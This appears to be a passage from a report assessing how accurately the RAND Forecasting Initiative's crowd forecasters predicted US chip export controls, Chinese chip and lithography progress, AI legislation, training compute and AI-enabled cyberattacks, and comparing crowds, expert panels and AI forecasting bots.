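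Strict wording helps avoid arguments about who was right, and the forecasters deserve credit for answering the criteria as written. But people who see only a question's title and percentage can be misled. The SMIC, A800 and 2025 questions all resolved "no" with low final forecasts, yet the US government tightened chip controls within a few months of each question. An analyst who took the three results as evidence of American restraint would have been wrong.

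Forecasters could also track the controls through company results, which are less open to dispute. In August 2025, Fortune reported that Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the latest quarter but still had revenue of $46.7 billion, up 56 per cent from a year earlier. The crowd in Good Judgment Open's *What will be NVIDIA's total revenue in the second quarter* (2025) had given a 53 per cent probability to the correct range, $46 billion to $48 billion.

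### Chinese chip output and INFER's alerts

INFER's alerts to government gave forecasters' reasons for a shift in the forecast, along with relevant news. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists five alerts from May 2022 to January 2023. Two were about chips: a July 2022 alert on plans for new chip factories and a November 2022 alert on Chinese chip production.

The November alert concerned the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *How many integrated circuit (IC) units will China produce in 2022* (2022). China made 359.4 billion chips in 2021, a third more than in 2020. Then demand weakened. Ann Cao reported in the *South China Morning Post* that output in October 2022 was 26.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, the largest monthly fall on record.

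Forecasters presumably began to take the range below 300 billion more seriously, but output stayed above it. Greg Gao of JW Insights put the total for January to November at 295.8 billion, so December needed only 4.2 billion more to reach 300 billion. That was less than a fifth of what China had made in October, a very weak month. The final forecast of 91 per cent for the correct range was, if anything, too low. When a crowd forecast is a plain average, a few people who have stopped updating can keep it too low in this way.

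The alert probably provided little early warning beyond China's own monthly statistics. Its value would have been in the explanations and in making officials who don't follow chip statistics aware that something had changed.

INFER's longer issue reports grouped forecasts under large questions, such as whether the United States would regain a two-generation lead in microelectronics. They covered chips and AI competitiveness through much of 2022. The last technology reports listed, about chip supply chains and AI disinformation, date from June 2023. Every issue report from October 2023 to May 2024 was about Iran or the war in Ukraine.

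### AI research, legislation and cyberattacks

In May 2022, INFER examined which countries would lead in AI. Its *Who is winning the AI race* (2022) divides the question into research, human capital and technology, using measures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects economic data. The research questions were about "high impact" publications, which are cited at a rate more than 50 per cent above the average for their field.

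| Question | Forecasters | Early forecast | Final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese institution has the most high-impact AI publications, 2022 | 33 | – | 73% | Yes |
| EU second in high-impact AI journal articles, 2022 | 31 | – | 76% | Yes |
| EU second in citations of high-impact AI publications, 2022 | 45 | – | 59% | Yes |
| Federal law regulating AI by the end of 2025 | – | 4% (1 May) | 1% | No |
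| Disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack by a state, before July 2026 | 67 | – | 4% | No |

The crowd favoured the right answer on all three research questions, which come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2022). Its Brier score was about 0.15 on *In 2022, will a Chinese institution have the most "high impact" AI*, 0.10 on *Which country will have published the second most "high impact" journal articles*, and 0.27 on *Which country or union will have the second most citations*. All three questions stayed open until the end of the year they covered, and rankings like these tend to change slowly.

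The publication measures are also a weak guide to who is ahead in AI. The European Union came second on both, but few people would call it the world's second AI power. INFER meant publications to be only part of the answer, since its plan also covered talent and technology.

The crowd correctly judged from the start that federal AI legislation was unlikely. It put the chance at 4 per cent on 1 May 2025, according to another RAND Forecasting Initiative snapshot, and at 1 per cent by 6 June. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* required a law with binding requirements aimed specifically at AI, and excluded executive orders, research funding and rules on publishing AI-generated images. Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms that Congress had passed mostly narrow AI provisions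 and no broad regulation by that June.

In early May, the crowd's forecast on the legislation question was much more accurate than its forecast on the export control question, as their Brier scores would have been 0.003 and 0.61 respectively. The two questions look like similar successes in the archive because the final forecasts were 1 and 5 per cent, and neither event happened.

The cyberattack question had demanding criteria. For a "yes", RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required substantial use of AI, a credible attribution to a state-linked group and measurable disruption to critical infrastructure. Spying alone did not qualify, which ruled out campaigns like the one Anthropic had disclosed a month before the question opened, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do 80 to 90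 per cent of the work. An attack that affected only Poland or Spain did not qualify either, because they are not individual members of the G20. Investigators can also take months to attribute an attack, so one in May or June 2026 that met the other criteria might have missed the deadline. The crowd's 4 per cent was a sensible answer to this question, but it is not an estimate of how likely states are to use AI in damaging attacks.

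### Training compute and the questions left open

Lennart Heim, the pro forecaster who studied computing power, told RAND that export control policy is based on the expectation that AI systems will require a lot of computing power and that AI hardware will keep improving. The programme's most direct question about this was whether anyone would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The question had separate answers for American and non-American organisations, and both could be correct.

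When the question opened in September 2025, the largest known model was Grok 4, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute. One doubling would bring the record to 10²⁷. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites research that found training compute doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2022. Even at a third of that speed, the record would pass 10²⁷ by March 2027.

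The crowd put the chance for an American organisation at 76 per cent on 1 December 2025, 81 per cent on 17 December and 85 per cent by about 18 January 2026, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative snapshots. For a non-American organisation, it rose only from 54 to 56 per cent. The second forecast is more striking because American chip controls are meant to keep this much computing power away from Chinese developers, though a European or Gulf company would also have counted.

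Some of the remaining doubt was probably about whether outsiders would be able to find out that a model had passed the threshold. Developers often keep training compute secret, so a "yes" depended on a company's own statement or an estimate from Epoch AI or other experts. Administrators would void the question if it emerged that a model published before the question opened had already passed the threshold.

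The question was still open when the programme closed in 2026, unless a qualifying model had appeared first. The same is probably true of a question on whether the United States or Britain would give tax incentives to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. In January 2026, the crowd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 20 per cent.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2021) covered research in 2022, but an administrator had still not resolved it by December 2025. When it closed to forecasts in April 2022, the crowd gave a 40 per cent chance that the share would be between 18 and 20 per cent.

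## Crowds against experts on long-range technology questions

Most of the forecasts above covered a period of about a year or less. In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its users about a harder, longer-term problem, whether China could build its own advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. RAND also asked a panel of experts about this subject, making it the programme's most direct comparison between a crowd and specialists.

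### Why lithography machines matter

Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines focus their light through a thin layer of water. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use a much shorter wavelength and print finer patterns. Chipmakers label each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, wrote that immersion DUV machines can make chips down to the 7 nm generation, but that China can't effectively go further without EUV. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, already produces 2 nm chips.

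The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines and has about 99 per cent of the immersion DUV market. In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, but China still imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion machines to China's main chipmakers. It would also ban servicing the ones they already have, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

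How much these controls achieve depends on how soon China can make replacements. If that takes two years, the main result may be that ASML loses its Chinese customers, but if it takes 15, the controls could limit China's supply of AI chips until about 2041.

### The crowd and the Delphi panel

Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, helped develop two questions to study China's options under the export controls: *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* and *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (both RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). Dang planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND analysts, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

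| | DUV question | EUV question |
|---|---|---|
| What a Chinese organisation must produce | Immersion DUV machines capable of high-volume manufacturing | EUV machines capable of high-volume manufacturing |
| Minimum speed | 140 wafers an hour | 90 wafers an hour |
| Deadline | Before 1 January 2026 | Before 1 January 2030 |
| Crowd forecast of "yes", about 5 November 2024 | 25% | 32% |
| Final crowd forecast of "yes", 30 November 2024 | 37% | 45% |
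| Outcome | Almost certainly "no" | Open |

A wafer is the silicon disc on which chips are made. The thresholds were about half the speed of ASML's latest machines, and machines used only for research, prototypes or demonstrations did not count. Dang was interested in whether China could meet all its advanced AI needs with domestic equipment, but the criteria did not require Chinese parts, so the question could have resolved "yes" while China still depended on foreign suppliers.

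The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise. RAND researchers invented the method for military forecasting. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared the two approaches in May 2026. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the study, both groups identified similar factors, but the panel was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had.

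RAND never scored the DUV question, but the answer looks clear. SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine by September 2025. Low-volume production became public only in July 2026, when reports gave a target of about five machines for the year, according to Tom's Hardware. Even those were meant for validation on production lines, and nobody had disclosed their speed.

The crowd's 37 per cent was high for something that had to happen within 13 months, given that SMEE, historically China's leading lithography company, had negligible sales of a much less advanced DUV machine that it first built in 2011. The forecast's Brier score was 2 × 0.37², or about 0.27, which is better than the 0.50 it would have scored by answering 50 per cent. But the crowd's forecast earlier in November would have scored about 0.13, so its apparent accuracy depended heavily on which day RAND stopped taking forecasts.

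One outcome is very weak evidence of which method is better. Suppose the panel had given 25 per cent (an invented figure). A "no" would then have a 75 per cent chance if the panel's number was right and a 63 per cent chance if the crowd's was. After a "no", someone who started with no preference between the two should favour the panel's number by only 54 to 46. The EUV question will add nothing to the comparison until it resolves, which could take until 2030.

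### The case against crowds at long range

Forecasting sites find good forecasters by scoring them, and long-range questions delay the scores for years. Foretell required its first pro forecasters to have ten resolved questions. If each question had taken ten years to resolve, Foretell could not have chosen anyone before 2030, and the programme had closed by then.

The lithography questions were worse in this respect, because forecasters knew they would never receive a score. The RAND Forecasting Initiative said this was because its stakeholders were interested in a longer time horizon. Forecasters were spared a five-year wait, but they also faced no penalty for a careless answer. Forecasting closed after less than six weeks, so nobody could update on the news of 2025. RAND's comparison was therefore a weak test of the crowd under the conditions that are supposed to make crowds accurate.

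A probability is also hard to use without the reasoning behind it. From a 45 per cent chance of Chinese EUV machines, an official can't tell whether forecasters expected a new Chinese light source or a machine assembled from smuggled parts. Faster American research might be the right response to a new light source, and better customs enforcement to smuggling.

The AI Futures Project called the forecasts from RAND and Metaculus, another public forecasting site, useful but sensitive to wording, and said they lacked detailed reasoning and data. Its example of bad wording was a Metaculus question about a "fully functional" EUV machine, a description that a single prototype might satisfy. RAND's questions mostly avoid this problem because they set a minimum speed and exclude prototypes. The complaint about reasoning seems fairer, because forecasters on RAND's site explained their forecasts in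 short comments but did not jointly produce an estimate of how long each stage of development should take.

Expert panels can suffer from the same faults. CSET surveyed seven semiconductor experts in 2021, but its question about when China would have an "internationally competitive" lithography industry could be read in many ways. RAND invented the Delphi method and also published one of its harshest criticisms. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires.

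### Forecasting China from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project asked when China would put its own lithography machines into large-scale commercial use, with immersion DUV for 7 nm chips and EUV for 5 nm chips. It started from how long the same work took ASML. One method takes the time the global industry needed to get from starting work to commercial production and adds it to the date China started. The other finds the old ASML machine most similar to China's current prototype and adds the time ASML needed to get from that machine to commercial production.

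| Method | Immersion DUV, 7 nm | EUV, 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Industry history, earliest | 2002 + 30 years = 2032 | 2015 + 23 years = 2038 |
| Industry history, latest | 2011 + 27 years = 2038 | 2021 + 23 years = 2044 |
| Matching machines, earliest | 2025 + 8 years = 2033 | 2025 + 12 years = 2037 |
| Matching machines, latest | 2025 + 11 years = 2036 | 2025 + 14 years = 2039 |

The project concluded that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that anyone predicting either in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

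These dates are for large-scale chip production, whereas RAND's questions asked about a capable machine, so the two are not directly comparable. ASML began shipping its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, three years before TSMC used EUV for 5 nm chips. Subtracting three years from the dates in the EUV column gives 2034 to 2041, still well after RAND's 2030 deadline. On this evidence, the crowd's 45 per cent forecast looks much too high.

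The difference is smaller for DUV. The project compares China's 2025 prototype with ASML's machines from 2007, two years before ASML shipped the first model in its main immersion line. If a machine like that first model would meet RAND's speed threshold, the same reasoning gives about 2027. So the crowd was probably a couple of years too early on this question.

The biggest weakness is that all of these figures come from the history of one company, ASML. The two methods roughly agree, but they share most of their data, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. ASML also succeeded, while Canon and Nikon tried to develop EUV and failed to commercialize it. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that China fails too.

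The industry method gives mixed results when applied to what China has already done. The global industry took 16 years to get from its first DUV research machine in 1988 to its first immersion machine in 2004. Adding 16 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 predicts a Chinese immersion machine in 2018, about seven years too early. Starting instead from the first commercial DUV machines of ASML (1991) and SMEE (2011) predicts 2024, which is about right. For an early EUV prototype, the method predicts 2024 or 2030, depending on when China's effort began, and China completed one in early 2025. It would not be surprising, then, if the method were off by five years or more in either direction.

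When ASML's own effort began is also debatable. The project counts 23 years from the formation of an industry consortium in 1997, while CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes a 30-year race. Using 30 years would move the industry estimate for Chinese EUV to between 2045 and 2051.

The project presents its dates as a starting point and discusses many reasons to adjust them. China already knows that tin droplets work as an EUV light source, whereas ASML first tried xenon. China has also hired former ASML employees and can take apart imported machines. But ASML could rely on world-class suppliers such as Zeiss for optics, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to risk production on domestic machines. AI might speed up the research by an amount nobody can estimate well. The project doesn't turn these considerations into a final probability, so readers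 have to judge how much to adjust the dates.

News since then has been mixed. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, report that the US Commerce Department told ASML in June that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China. The Chinese DUV machines announced in July can reportedly make 7 nm chips, and about 20 of the machines are planned for 2027, but many of their parts come from Japan. China's EUV prototype had not yet printed a pattern on a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese government wants chips from it by 2028, but people involved told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

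### Shorter questions and mixed teams

Supporters of crowd forecasting can answer the feedback problem by adding short-term questions linked to the long-term one. The programme had already tried this on lithography. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022), 60 people forecast whether SMEE would add a new lithography machine to its website that year. The question was easy to check but not very informative, because a company can announce a machine that is never used. SMEE announced a more advanced immersion machine in 2023, and no chipmaker has ever used it.

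The crowd also did well on short-term questions about ASML. It gave the correct range a probability of 83 per cent in a RAND Forecasting Initiative question from 2022 and 76 per cent in another from early 2026. These were final forecasts, and ASML's results are weak evidence about Chinese engineering.

Better questions would track whether factories are using the machines. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for published speed and yield figures from a Chinese chipmaker, delivery of close to the 20 machines planned for 2027, and a first wafer from the EUV prototype before 2028. The AI Futures Project also considers adoption by chipmakers a much better signal than announcements. A crowd could forecast all of these developments and be scored within two years, and the results would show whether China was ahead of or behind ASML's old schedule. The two approaches work quite well together here because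 the crowd can estimate the next steps against a schedule taken from history.

Written rationales help supply the explanation that crowd forecasts otherwise lack, especially if specialists read and challenge them. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman propose combining scenario planning with crowd forecasts, much as Foretell did in 2020. Some people have already contributed to both kinds of work. Lennart Heim, one of the programme's pro forecasters, and Saif Khan, who co-wrote Foretell's chip scenarios, both gave feedback on the AI Futures Project's forecast.

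### How forecasters and specialists have done elsewhere

Evidence on forecasts of ten years or more is scarce. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help at long range, depending on the subject. Forecasting lithography seems closer to forecasting nuclear weapons, since both technologies require a long series of difficult engineering steps that specialists can follow.

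Forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned paid forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best AI model to solve about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it solved 50 per cent, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared 80 experts with 89 "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all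 the resolved questions, but that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

That gives some support for asking specialists about AI, though they were badly wrong too. It doesn't justify moving every technology forecast earlier, because the lithography crowd made the opposite mistake and expected China to progress faster than it did. One possible explanation is that software can improve in months, while a lithography machine needs thousands of suppliers and years of factory testing.

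### Can AI replace the crowd?

AI systems are now about as good as strong human forecasters on short-range questions, but they were clearly worse two years ago. Superforecasters beat the best models in the first results from *ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024), a test of AI forecasting that drew some of its questions from the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). One win may be luck, so a comparison of teams is more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots statistically tied on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from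 about 20 points in spring 2025.

An organisation starting a programme like Foretell today would have little reason to rely on a public crowd alone for questions about next quarter's chip exports. Bots can update hundreds of forecasts every day and write a rationale for each one. But human forecasts may still be useful as an input to models. ForecastBench gave some models the human crowd's forecast along with the question. Models that depend on such forecasts would lose them if the crowds disappeared.

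None of these contests tests forecasts five or ten years ahead. AI forecasts over that range take as long to check as human ones. Testing AI on old questions is difficult because a current model may have learned the answers in training, so a fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the outcomes were known.
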